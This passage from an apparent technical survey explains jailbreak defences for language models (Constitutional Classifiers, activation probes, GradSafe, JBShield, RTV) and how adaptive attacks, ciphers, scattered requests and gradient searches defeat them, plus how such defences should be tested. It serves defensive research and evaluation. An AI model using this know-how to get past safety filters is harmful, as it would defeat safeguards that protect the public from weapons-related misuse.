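More than nine out of ten blocked prompts are therefore harmless. Perfect detection would hardly change this, since it would catch only five more attacks than the current 95. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 wrongly blocked prompts, and nearly half of all blocks would then be correct. Whether stopping 95 attacks justifies blocking 1,000 harmless prompts depends on what the attackers were asking for.

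### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic built its filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it considers a single missed attack unusually harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as ways of prompting that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. These can include role-plays and ciphers as well as universal suffixes. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to build such a weapon.

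The training data come from written rules, which the developers call a constitution. The rules list forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers then translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add harmless prompts from contractors. The permitted subjects are needed to teach the classifier to let through harmless questions close to the forbidden ones. To cover a new threat, the developers change the rules and generate new data.

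With this design, the filter protects only against the topics its rules cover. If the rules cover only weapons, a request about credit card fraud with an attack suffix would pass the filter, and the system ASR for that request would equal the undefended ASR.

The 2025 system has one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier produces a new score after every token, and the service stops the answer as soon as the score crosses the threshold. The developers train it to predict from each unfinished answer whether the complete one will be harmful. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens, the main part of the loss is

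$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[-y\log p_t-(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

At the start of training, $p_t$ is the classifier's score at token $t$. The developers gradually replace it with the highest score up to that token. This matches how the service uses the classifier, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

### The prototype and the later version

Anthropic published results for two systems that are easy to confuse. Human testers attacked a prototype, and automated tests measured a later, more practical version.

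To test the prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total on ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted reached, on all ten questions, half the detail of answers from a model without safety training. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so this result doesn't show that a usable filter can be as robust.

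The highest scores mostly came from exploiting the grading. Some reports used questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, and others contained answers that earned points by being very long. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked as intended. A programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

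Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random sample of the testers' prompts against different configurations. About 16% obtained a harmful answer from a model without safety training, and about 14% from the ordinary safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%.

For the later version, they trained smaller classifiers with new rules on chemical weapons and many more examples of permitted content. They tested it with synthetic jailbreak attempts, including kinds absent from training. The attack success rate was 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

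The undefended ASR was 14% on the human testers' prompts and 86% on the synthetic set, although both tests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the difference comes from the choice of prompts. Many of the human testers had changed their questions so much that even a model without safety training gave no harmful answer. The researchers had removed all synthetic prompts that failed on such a model. Neither figure is specific to suffixes or estimates how often a typical jailbreak would work.

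The later version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

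In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a system with these classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words. The participants had an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas the operator of a live service could have updated them after the first success.

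### Checking the question and answer together

Anthropic reports that two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several later versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The law firm Burges Salmon says that the testers found universal jailbreaks, ways to evade the filters with ciphers, and automated ways to improve attacks, and that Anthropic changed the system's architecture in response.

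Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the 2025 design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, which made the request hard for the input classifier to find. The attacker could also disguise the answer so that it made sense only together with the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive. Their remedy, an exchange classifier, checks the answer alongside the prompt while the model is writing. It can recognise a code word defined in the prompt and catch a scattered request once the model starts to reassemble it.

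The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the earlier pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1+e\,c_2$$

The cascade's first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the cascade used about 43% as much compute as running the second stage on every exchange. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the operator can set a low threshold for flagging exchanges there. The threshold has to be low because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

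### A probe inside the model

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on activations the protected model has already computed. At token $t$ it calculates

$$p_t=\sigma(z_t),\qquad z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the score $z_t$ to a probability between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

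The training labels apply to complete exchanges, which causes a problem for a probe that must judge every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence. If the training treated every token alike, it would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that sentence, even though nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weight each position in the loss by

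$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With the paper's setting of $\tau=1$, a position with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for rating the shared opening as harmless, but heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange. The averaging prevents one odd token from stopping an answer.

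When the probe's score crosses its threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combined score worked better on recorded jailbreaks than either score alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifier did.

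These are the results for all four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
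| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computation. Anthropic says it uses about 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures come from two different systems measured on different traffic. Compared with the earlier design in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have blocked. Some of those queries may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate could be lower.

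The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Participants in the 2025 public demonstration, who did find one, spent more than twice as long. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme later found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

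Hours of human testing do not measure what a search program can do. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a fully automated black-box attack, which it believes is the first automated one to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack is not GCG, but it weakens the case for treating a filter's resistance to human testers as evidence about automated search.

A system without a known universal jailbreak can still give some harmful answers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a jailbreak. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak against Claude Mythos, and that it called the reported one "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

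### Comparing gradients

Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than a text filter, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. Tests of other detectors that use a model's internal signals cast some doubt on this argument.

GradSafe uses gradients. It adds an agreeable word such as "Sure" to the prompt and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that word more likely. For harmful prompts, these gradients tend to point in a similar direction. The defender averages the gradients from a few known harmful prompts to get a reference $g_{\text{unsafe}}$, and scores a new prompt $x$ by

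$$S(x)=\cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x\oplus t,\,t),\;g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the agreeable word, $x\oplus t$ is the prompt followed by that word, and $\theta_S$ is the part of the weights where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. The method needs no separate classifier and produces a score before the model writes anything.

GradSafe is designed for single prompts. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied it to 537 conversations in which people had spread a harmful request over several messages. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

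With groups of three messages and Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations came from a language model and 0.76 when they came from real users. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them, but 90.9% of the real ones. The researchers left in a few real conversations that contained jailbreak templates, because real traffic includes them, but these can't explain such a high rate.

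Long inputs weakened the signal, much as ordinary text dilutes the perplexity of a suffix. Scoring messages one at a time gave an AUC of 0.81, while scoring the whole history gave 0.74. Even with single messages, a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless conversations caught only about half the attacks. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, no setting gave an AUC above 0.59.

The detector failed against Crescendo, an automated method that starts with innocent questions and moves gradually towards a harmful one. Its AUC was 0.50 on single messages, no better than chance, and 0.31 on groups of three, where it usually rated successful attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. Llama Guard 3 did worse in the same test, at 0.15, but the researchers gave it only the user's messages, and in these attacks the harmful content usually appears in the model's answer.

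None of these attacks used a suffix, so the detection rates don't carry over to GCG. The false alarms are relevant to any defence of this type, because they depend on the harmless traffic and the threshold, not on the attack. A developer who had tested only synthetic conversations would not have known that the filter would block nine out of ten real ones.

### JBShield and its repair

JBShield measures the model's activations at the last token of the prompt along two directions. The first separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the second separates jailbreak prompts from the same harmful requests without the attack. The detector flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. To steer the model back towards a refusal, a second component can strengthen the harm signal in the activations and weaken the jailbreak signal.

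Its developers had reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even against a version of GCG adapted to the defence. Derya and Sunar designed a different adaptive attack with full access to the model and the detector. This attack had an average ASR of 46.2% against the detector over five configurations, with a maximum of 53.4%. With the second component active, the maximum was 30.7%. When they recalibrated the defence with different numbers of example prompts, the rates varied from 43.6% to 64.1% for the detector and from 26.4% to 38.0% with the second component. The defence's developers had not described their adaptive attack in detail or published its code, so it is hard to tell why that attack failed.

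These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no suffix. For the 53.4% result, the search produced suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of those suffixes worked. Counted over all requests, as ASR normally is, the rate was still 47%, and the corresponding rate for the second component was 27%.

The repaired version, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses the refusal direction. It measures how closely the activations align with this direction in three layers and at the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. The defender computes the same numbers for known harmless prompts and for known harmful prompts without an attack. If $f(x)$ is the list of numbers for a new prompt, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of one of the two groups, the distance from that group is

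$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the group normally varies little. RTV flags a prompt if it is far from both groups. A plain harmful request lies close to the harmful group and passes, so the model still has to refuse it. Calibrating RTV requires no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs 30 for each type of attack and works only if the type is known.

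RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield when its threshold was meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% of them when it was meant to flag 1%. On the service with a million prompts, the 5% threshold would block about 50,000 harmless prompts and the 1% threshold about 10,000, to stop at most 100 attacks. The harmless test prompts were simple instructions from a public dataset, so real traffic might cause many more false alarms, as it did with GradSafe.

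RTV was worse than JBShield at detecting three older attacks. It caught 88% of ordinary GCG prompts against JBShield's 98%, 72% of AutoDAN prompts against 97%, and 58% of PAIR prompts against 77%. It did as well or better on the other six attack types, which included encoded prompts and translations into Zulu.

Derya and Sunar then attacked their own detector, again with full access. Their best attack had an ASR of 7% and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Most searches reached the step limit, but the successful ones finished much earlier on average. The researchers concluded that a few requests are easy to attack and the rest are hard, in which case a longer search would gain little.

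Full access is unrealistic for a closed commercial model. It is more realistic when a company hosts an open-weight model, because an attacker would have to guess only the detector's settings. The 7% is the best result from two attacks that the detector's designers devised and tested on a single model, so someone else's attack might well do better.

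## How is a defence tested, and why do near-zero success rates often fail to hold?

JBShield's developers reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, and Derya and Sunar later reached 53.4% against the same detector. Both figures can be correct, because an ASR measures a defence against a particular attack, and a stronger attack gives a higher figure.

Let $h_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $i$ out of the defended system, and 0 if not. If $A$ is the set of all attacks that a given attacker could carry out, then for every attack $a$ in that set

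$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a'\in A}h_i(a')$$

An experiment measures the share of requests for which the tested attacks succeed. The defender wants to know the share for which at least one attack within the attacker's reach would succeed, which is at least as high. A certificate such as the one for erase-and-check puts an upper bound on this true share, but only for one kind of attack. Other defences have no such bound, and how close the measured share comes to the true one depends on how hard the testers tried.

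### Replayed, generic and adaptive attacks

The easiest test is to replay existing attack strings. Alon and Kamfonas tested their perplexity detector this way, with prompts that GCG had produced for an unprotected model. Such a test is simple to repeat, and it shows whether a defence would stop someone who copies a suffix from the internet. It can't show what happens when an attacker adapts to the defence. Old strings may also have stopped working on newer models, in which case they fail with or without the defence.

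Researchers can instead run a standard attack such as GCG afresh, without adapting it to the defence. This adds more when the defence is in the model's weights, as with R2D2 or circuit breakers, because GCG then computes its gradients on the defended model and looks for suffixes that work there. When the defence is a separate filter, GCG's loss doesn't account for it, so the result is hardly different from a replay. In either case, a failure may only mean that this particular attack, with its usual settings and running time, was poorly suited to the defence.

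The most demanding test is an adaptive attack on the whole system, in which the attackers know how the defence works and choose the loss, search method and running time to suit it. Jain and colleagues did this on a small scale when they added perplexity to GCG's loss. A serious attempt that fails is some evidence of robustness, and the evidence is stronger the more skill and effort went into the attack, while a successful attack refutes the defender's claim for every attacker with the same access and resources.

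Weaker tests are still common. The 2026 review *SoK* compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaks and found that 20 of them judged attacks only by their success rate (ASR). The review considers ASR alone a poor guide to attackers who adapt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most security tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) use one fixed attack strategy.

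### What happened with image classifiers

Defences for image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. An attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels, following the gradient of a loss step by step, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. A defence may stop this attack by making the classifier answer correctly on such images, or it may only make the gradients useless for finding them, so that the images still exist and still fool the classifier.

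In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been proposed as robust to attackers with white-box access, and seven relied on spoiled gradients. Some contained operations that have no useful gradient. Others altered the image at random, so that a gradient was correct for only one random draw. Still others chained so many computations that the gradient shrank towards zero or became extremely large.

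There was a way around each of these obstacles. If $t$ is a random alteration and $f$ the classifier's output, for example, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

so an attacker can average the gradients over many random draws and follow the average. With techniques like this, the researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Six of the seven were left with an accuracy of between 0% and 9%. The two defences that did not spoil gradients both used adversarial training, and one of them still classified 47% of images correctly. The researchers' attacks did not contradict what its developers had claimed.

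Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of spoiled gradients. One is that black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Another is that an attack fails even when it can change the image without limit. Other researchers began to use the list as a test that a sound defence should pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs do not always appear, so a defence can pass the test and still depend on spoiled gradients.

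Suffix attacks can face the same obstacle, because GCG uses gradients to shortlist token replacements. SmoothLLM's random changes block those gradients, and TrapSuffix trains the model so that its gradients lead towards trap tokens. A low GCG success rate against either defence could mean that few working suffixes remain, or only that GCG no longer finds them.

Almost none of the image defences published in 2017 came with an adaptive test, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences and got past all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness. Nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but researchers had often reused one that beat an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required.

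Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to keep the attack simple and to attack the complete defence, including any preprocessing of the input. They also recommend using a loss for which a better value always means a stronger attack. GCG's loss does not meet this standard because it depends only on the opening of the answer.

No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. That now seems less certain, because *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. It proposes that testing a defence should, at a minimum, include this kind of automated research.

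### Searches that missed known solutions

A search can also fail because it is weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, which appeared shortly before GCG, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used two older search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make Vicuna produce a toxic word or phrase. With up to 30 tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches missed inputs that would have worked.

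To find out whether the searches were strong enough to tell, the researchers built test cases with a solution they already knew. They used the small model GPT-2 and proceeded as follows:

1. They took a short piece of text from Wikipedia and put many different token sequences in front of it. They tried every possible sequence, or a random million where there were too many.
2. They recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, it almost always produces "Obama", but a few unusual openings lead to something else.
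3. They chose a very rare result, one that occurred about once in a million, as the target. At least one sequence was then certain to produce it.
4. They ran each search method and counted a success if it found any sequence that produced the target.

The researchers also let the methods use more tokens than the known solution needed, which should have made the task easier. These were the success rates:

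| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA, the better method, missed almost nine out of ten solutions, and still missed more than two thirds with ten times as many tokens. The targets were rare but harmless words, so the experiment does not measure how many harmful answers the searches had missed on Vicuna. But it shows that their failure on Vicuna was weak evidence of robustness, especially since GPT-2 should be easier to attack. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed against safety-trained models. GCG, published the same year, succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna-7B, although it was tested with different requests and a different measure of success.

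The value of a failed attack can be put in numbers. Suppose a tester considers it equally likely that a working suffix exists for a request and that none does. If the search finds an existing suffix with probability $s$, then after a failure

$$\Pr[\text{a suffix exists}\mid\text{search failed}]=\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

With ARCA's rate of 11.1%, a failed search lowers the probability that a suffix exists from 50% to 47%. With a search that finds 95% of existing suffixes, the probability would fall to 5%. For a real defence, nobody can find $s$ by trying every suffix, because a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes.

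### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

By 2025, researchers had published many defences for language models, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve of these defences. They argued that defenders had tested either by replaying fixed prompts or by running generic attacks with too little computing power, and that the testing of language models had fallen behind what was normal for image classifiers a decade earlier.

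The team used four methods of attack. Each involves proposing prompts, scoring them, keeping the best and trying to improve on them. One was a GCG-style gradient search. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team chose the methods it thought most likely to work, and it checked the successful attacks by hand.

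Most of the defences had an ASR above 90% under these attacks, though most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Only two of the twelve are defences against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised safety text to the prompt, and its ASR on HarmBench requests was 98% with reinforcement learning and 96% with the gradient search. Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal representation of harmful content, had an ASR of 100%, whereas GCG had succeeded on 2.5% of requests to the protected Llama 3 model in the original tests.

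The 100% success rate came from prompts written by a language model, not from GCG. It shows that circuit breakers don't protect a model against every wording of an attack, but it doesn't show how often a meaningless suffix would succeed. Derya and Sunar cite an earlier study by Schwinn and Geisler that also reached 100% on both published circuit-breaker models. That attack changed the embeddings directly, so it needed white-box access.

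The other ten defences, including all four detectors in the study, are for prompt injection. The difference matters especially for detectors, because an injected instruction may look harmless, while a GCG prompt usually contains an openly harmful request. The study did not test classifiers that look for harmful content in requests or answers, so its detector results can't be applied to them.

The injection results do show how far a static test can mislead. The team used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model handles emails, calendars and messages that may contain an attacker's instructions. The static attack was AgentDojo's standard template, and the adaptive one was the search that rewrites earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries. This is a selection of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

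| Defence | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
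| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Judged by the static test alone, MELON and PIGuard would look perfect. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other defences, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the system completed. On another model, GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded even without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A new defence tested on GPT-5 Mini with the static template would therefore have shown an ASR of 0% even if it did nothing.

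The automated search was not the strongest attack either. In 29 scenarios that both the search and the human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together in 100%. This comparison sets one run of a program against up to several hundred people. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of success in some scenario, at least one of them would succeed with a probability of

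$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is therefore better evidence that many varied attempts help than that people are better attackers, and Nasr and colleagues expected that several independent runs would help the search.

### Attackers with fewer resources

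Nasr and colleagues asked whether a defence can be beaten, not how hard it is to beat. They assumed that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, as is usual in computer security. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a group of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. But the operator of a service also needs to know how many people would make that effort.

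The attacks often had feedback that a chatbot user would lack. When the search attacked a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The reinforcement learning attack on RPO and circuit breakers used the probability that the protected model assigned to a harmful text. It also used a closed attacking model without safety training, which few outsiders could obtain. Someone who sends suspicious prompts to a commercial service usually gets a refusal with no score, and may lose their account.

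Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The query counts in the table are also small, although a strong language model had to write each new attempt.

A defence that attackers can beat may still reduce how often they succeed. In the human competition, 11.1% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% with it. But with GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the rate rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks and are a useful but limited part of a larger defence.

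In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025) at the company Scale AI argue that much published work on red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, has the wrong priorities. They want testers to start from clear safety requirements for a product, concentrate on what real attackers might do, and examine whole systems. This is a reason to limit the attacker in a test to realistic means, but not to go back to replaying old attack strings, since even a weak attacker can change a prompt after a refusal.

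### A test procedure

A useful test begins with a description of the attacker. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind, and what they assume about those attackers. For a suffix attack, this means stating whether the attacker has the model's weights, what the attacker can learn from the filter, and how many queries and how much computing time the attacker has. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, treats the attacking model and its search budget as part of the measurement, because a success rate has no clear meaning without them.

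The testers should then run the attack on the bare model. An attack that fails there, as the static template did on GPT-5 Mini, can't be used to test the defence. Outside testers need the developer's help with this step. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for the ability to switch safeguards off and on, a version of the model without safety training, and information about the safeguards in place.

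After that, the attack should target the complete system, and only a harmful answer that reaches the user should count. Some safeguards would disrupt such a test. If the service keeps closing the testers' accounts, they spend their time opening new ones. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a paper written partly at UK AISI, propose to leave the accounts open and tell testers when they would have lost them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the evaluators add that time to the result. If a replacement takes three hours, a tester who worked for ten hours and would have lost four accounts has a total of 22 hours. (The numbers are invented.)

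Testers should raise the budget until the results level off. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) varied the number of probes used to select the attack, and measured the risk remaining after the defence on a continuous scale instead of counting successes. On Gemma 3, when attack selection took the defence into account, the remaining risk was 0.85 with four probes and 0.87 with sixteen, so a larger budget would probably have changed little. When selection ignored the defence, the risk reached only 0.57.

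On Qwen 3.8, the risk from defence-aware attacks was much lower, but it rose from 0.018 to 0.044 over the same range and had not levelled off. These attacks became the more dangerous kind only with sixteen probes. Anyone who stopped the experiment at four probes would have concluded that knowing the defence did not help the attacker.

Human testers should come next, since they may try attacks that no program has tried. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling them which defences are in place, and advise academic researchers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand. In the plan by Clymer and colleagues, testers have at least the resources of the attackers they represent, and are paid more if they show that more harm is possible. The example attacker is a novice working alone with less than $30,000, so the testers should on average be more competent than this novice.

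The plan replaces the single success rate with a curve for each tester, showing how many harmful requests they got answered after a given number of hours. Evaluators grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. They then combine the curves and compare the effort with the time that real attackers would be willing to spend. The length of a test matters because Anthropic's seven-day public challenge, for example, would have reported no complete success if it had stopped after five days.

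The same report should give the false positive rate, the extra computation and the delay per request, all measured with the settings that produced the ASR. The *Systematic Survey* notes that most published evaluations of agent security leave out false positives, and gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. Such a defence would look excellent from its attack figures alone, but nobody could use it. Computation and delay matter because a defence that runs the model ten times may be too expensive for the service that needs it.

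A test result also goes out of date as people find new attacks. UK AISI therefore recommends regular reassessment after release. Clymer and colleagues propose that a team keep searching for weaknesses while the system is in use, and monitor social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. When the estimated risk approaches a limit set in advance, the developer would have to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

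## How far do published success rates fall when a defence is added?

A filter lowers an attack's success rate only when it blocks attempts that would otherwise have worked. If $u$ is the undefended ASR and $q$ is the probability that a successful attack passes every check, then

$$\text{system ASR}=u\,q$$

If an attack succeeds on 80% of requests to the model alone, and the filters let through 10% of those successes, its attack success rate (ASR) against the whole system is 8%.

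Many studies report an overall pass rate $p$ instead of $q$. It covers every attack prompt, including those that the model refused anyway. If $f$ is the probability that a failed attack passes the checks, then

$$p=u\,q+(1-u)\,f$$

When an attack rarely succeeds, $p$ mostly reflects $f$ and contains little information about $q$. With an output filter, $f$ and $q$ can differ widely, because a failed attack usually ends in a refusal, which the filter should let through. If an attack succeeds on 10% of requests and the filter blocks every harmful answer and nothing else, the overall pass rate $p$ is 90% and the system ASR is zero.

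With an input filter, the error can go the other way. The model and the filter may both recognise the most obvious requests, so the filter blocks many prompts that the model would have refused anyway and misses the ones that succeed.

### Measured rates for GCG

The 2025 review *SoK* measured both rates for GCG on Llama-3-8B, with 100 harmful requests and GPT-4o as judge. Without a filter, 13 attacks succeeded. The table compares the measured system ASR with an estimate calculated by multiplying the undefended ASR by the overall pass rate. All the detectors in the table work on the prompt or on the model's processing of it.

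| Detector | Prompts passed | Estimate | Measured system ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 8% | 10% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 5% | 10% |
| Gradient Cuff | 14% | 2% | 8% |
| SelfDefend | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 0.3% | 2% |

The estimate is too low in every row except Prompt Guard's. Llama Guard blocked 61 of the 100 prompts but removed only three of the 13 successes. The estimate is furthest off for Gradient Cuff, which passed 14 prompts, eight of them successful attacks. If the same 13 attacks would have worked without it, Gradient Cuff let through 62% of the successes and only 7% of the failures. It judges a prompt by the model's tendency to refuse it, which probably explains why it mostly stopped attacks that were going to fail.

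With only 13 successes, one request changes $q$ by almost eight percentage points, so small differences between detectors mean little. The larger errors can still mislead. Gradient Cuff reduced the success rate of GCG only from 13% to 8%, although its 86% block rate on GCG prompts, seen alone, would lead readers to expect a large fall.

*SoK* also tested three of the filters on the model's answers. The system ASR was 9% for Llama Guard, 5% for WildGuard and 4% for GuardReasoner, a filter that reasons in writing before it decides. When checking prompts, GuardReasoner had stopped every successful GCG attack and WildGuard all but two. Checking answers was therefore not clearly better than checking prompts for these attacks, perhaps because a GCG prompt still contains the harmful request in plain words. But the two best prompt filters also had comparatively high false positive rates on harmless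 questions that resemble harmful ones, and GuardReasoner added a long delay.

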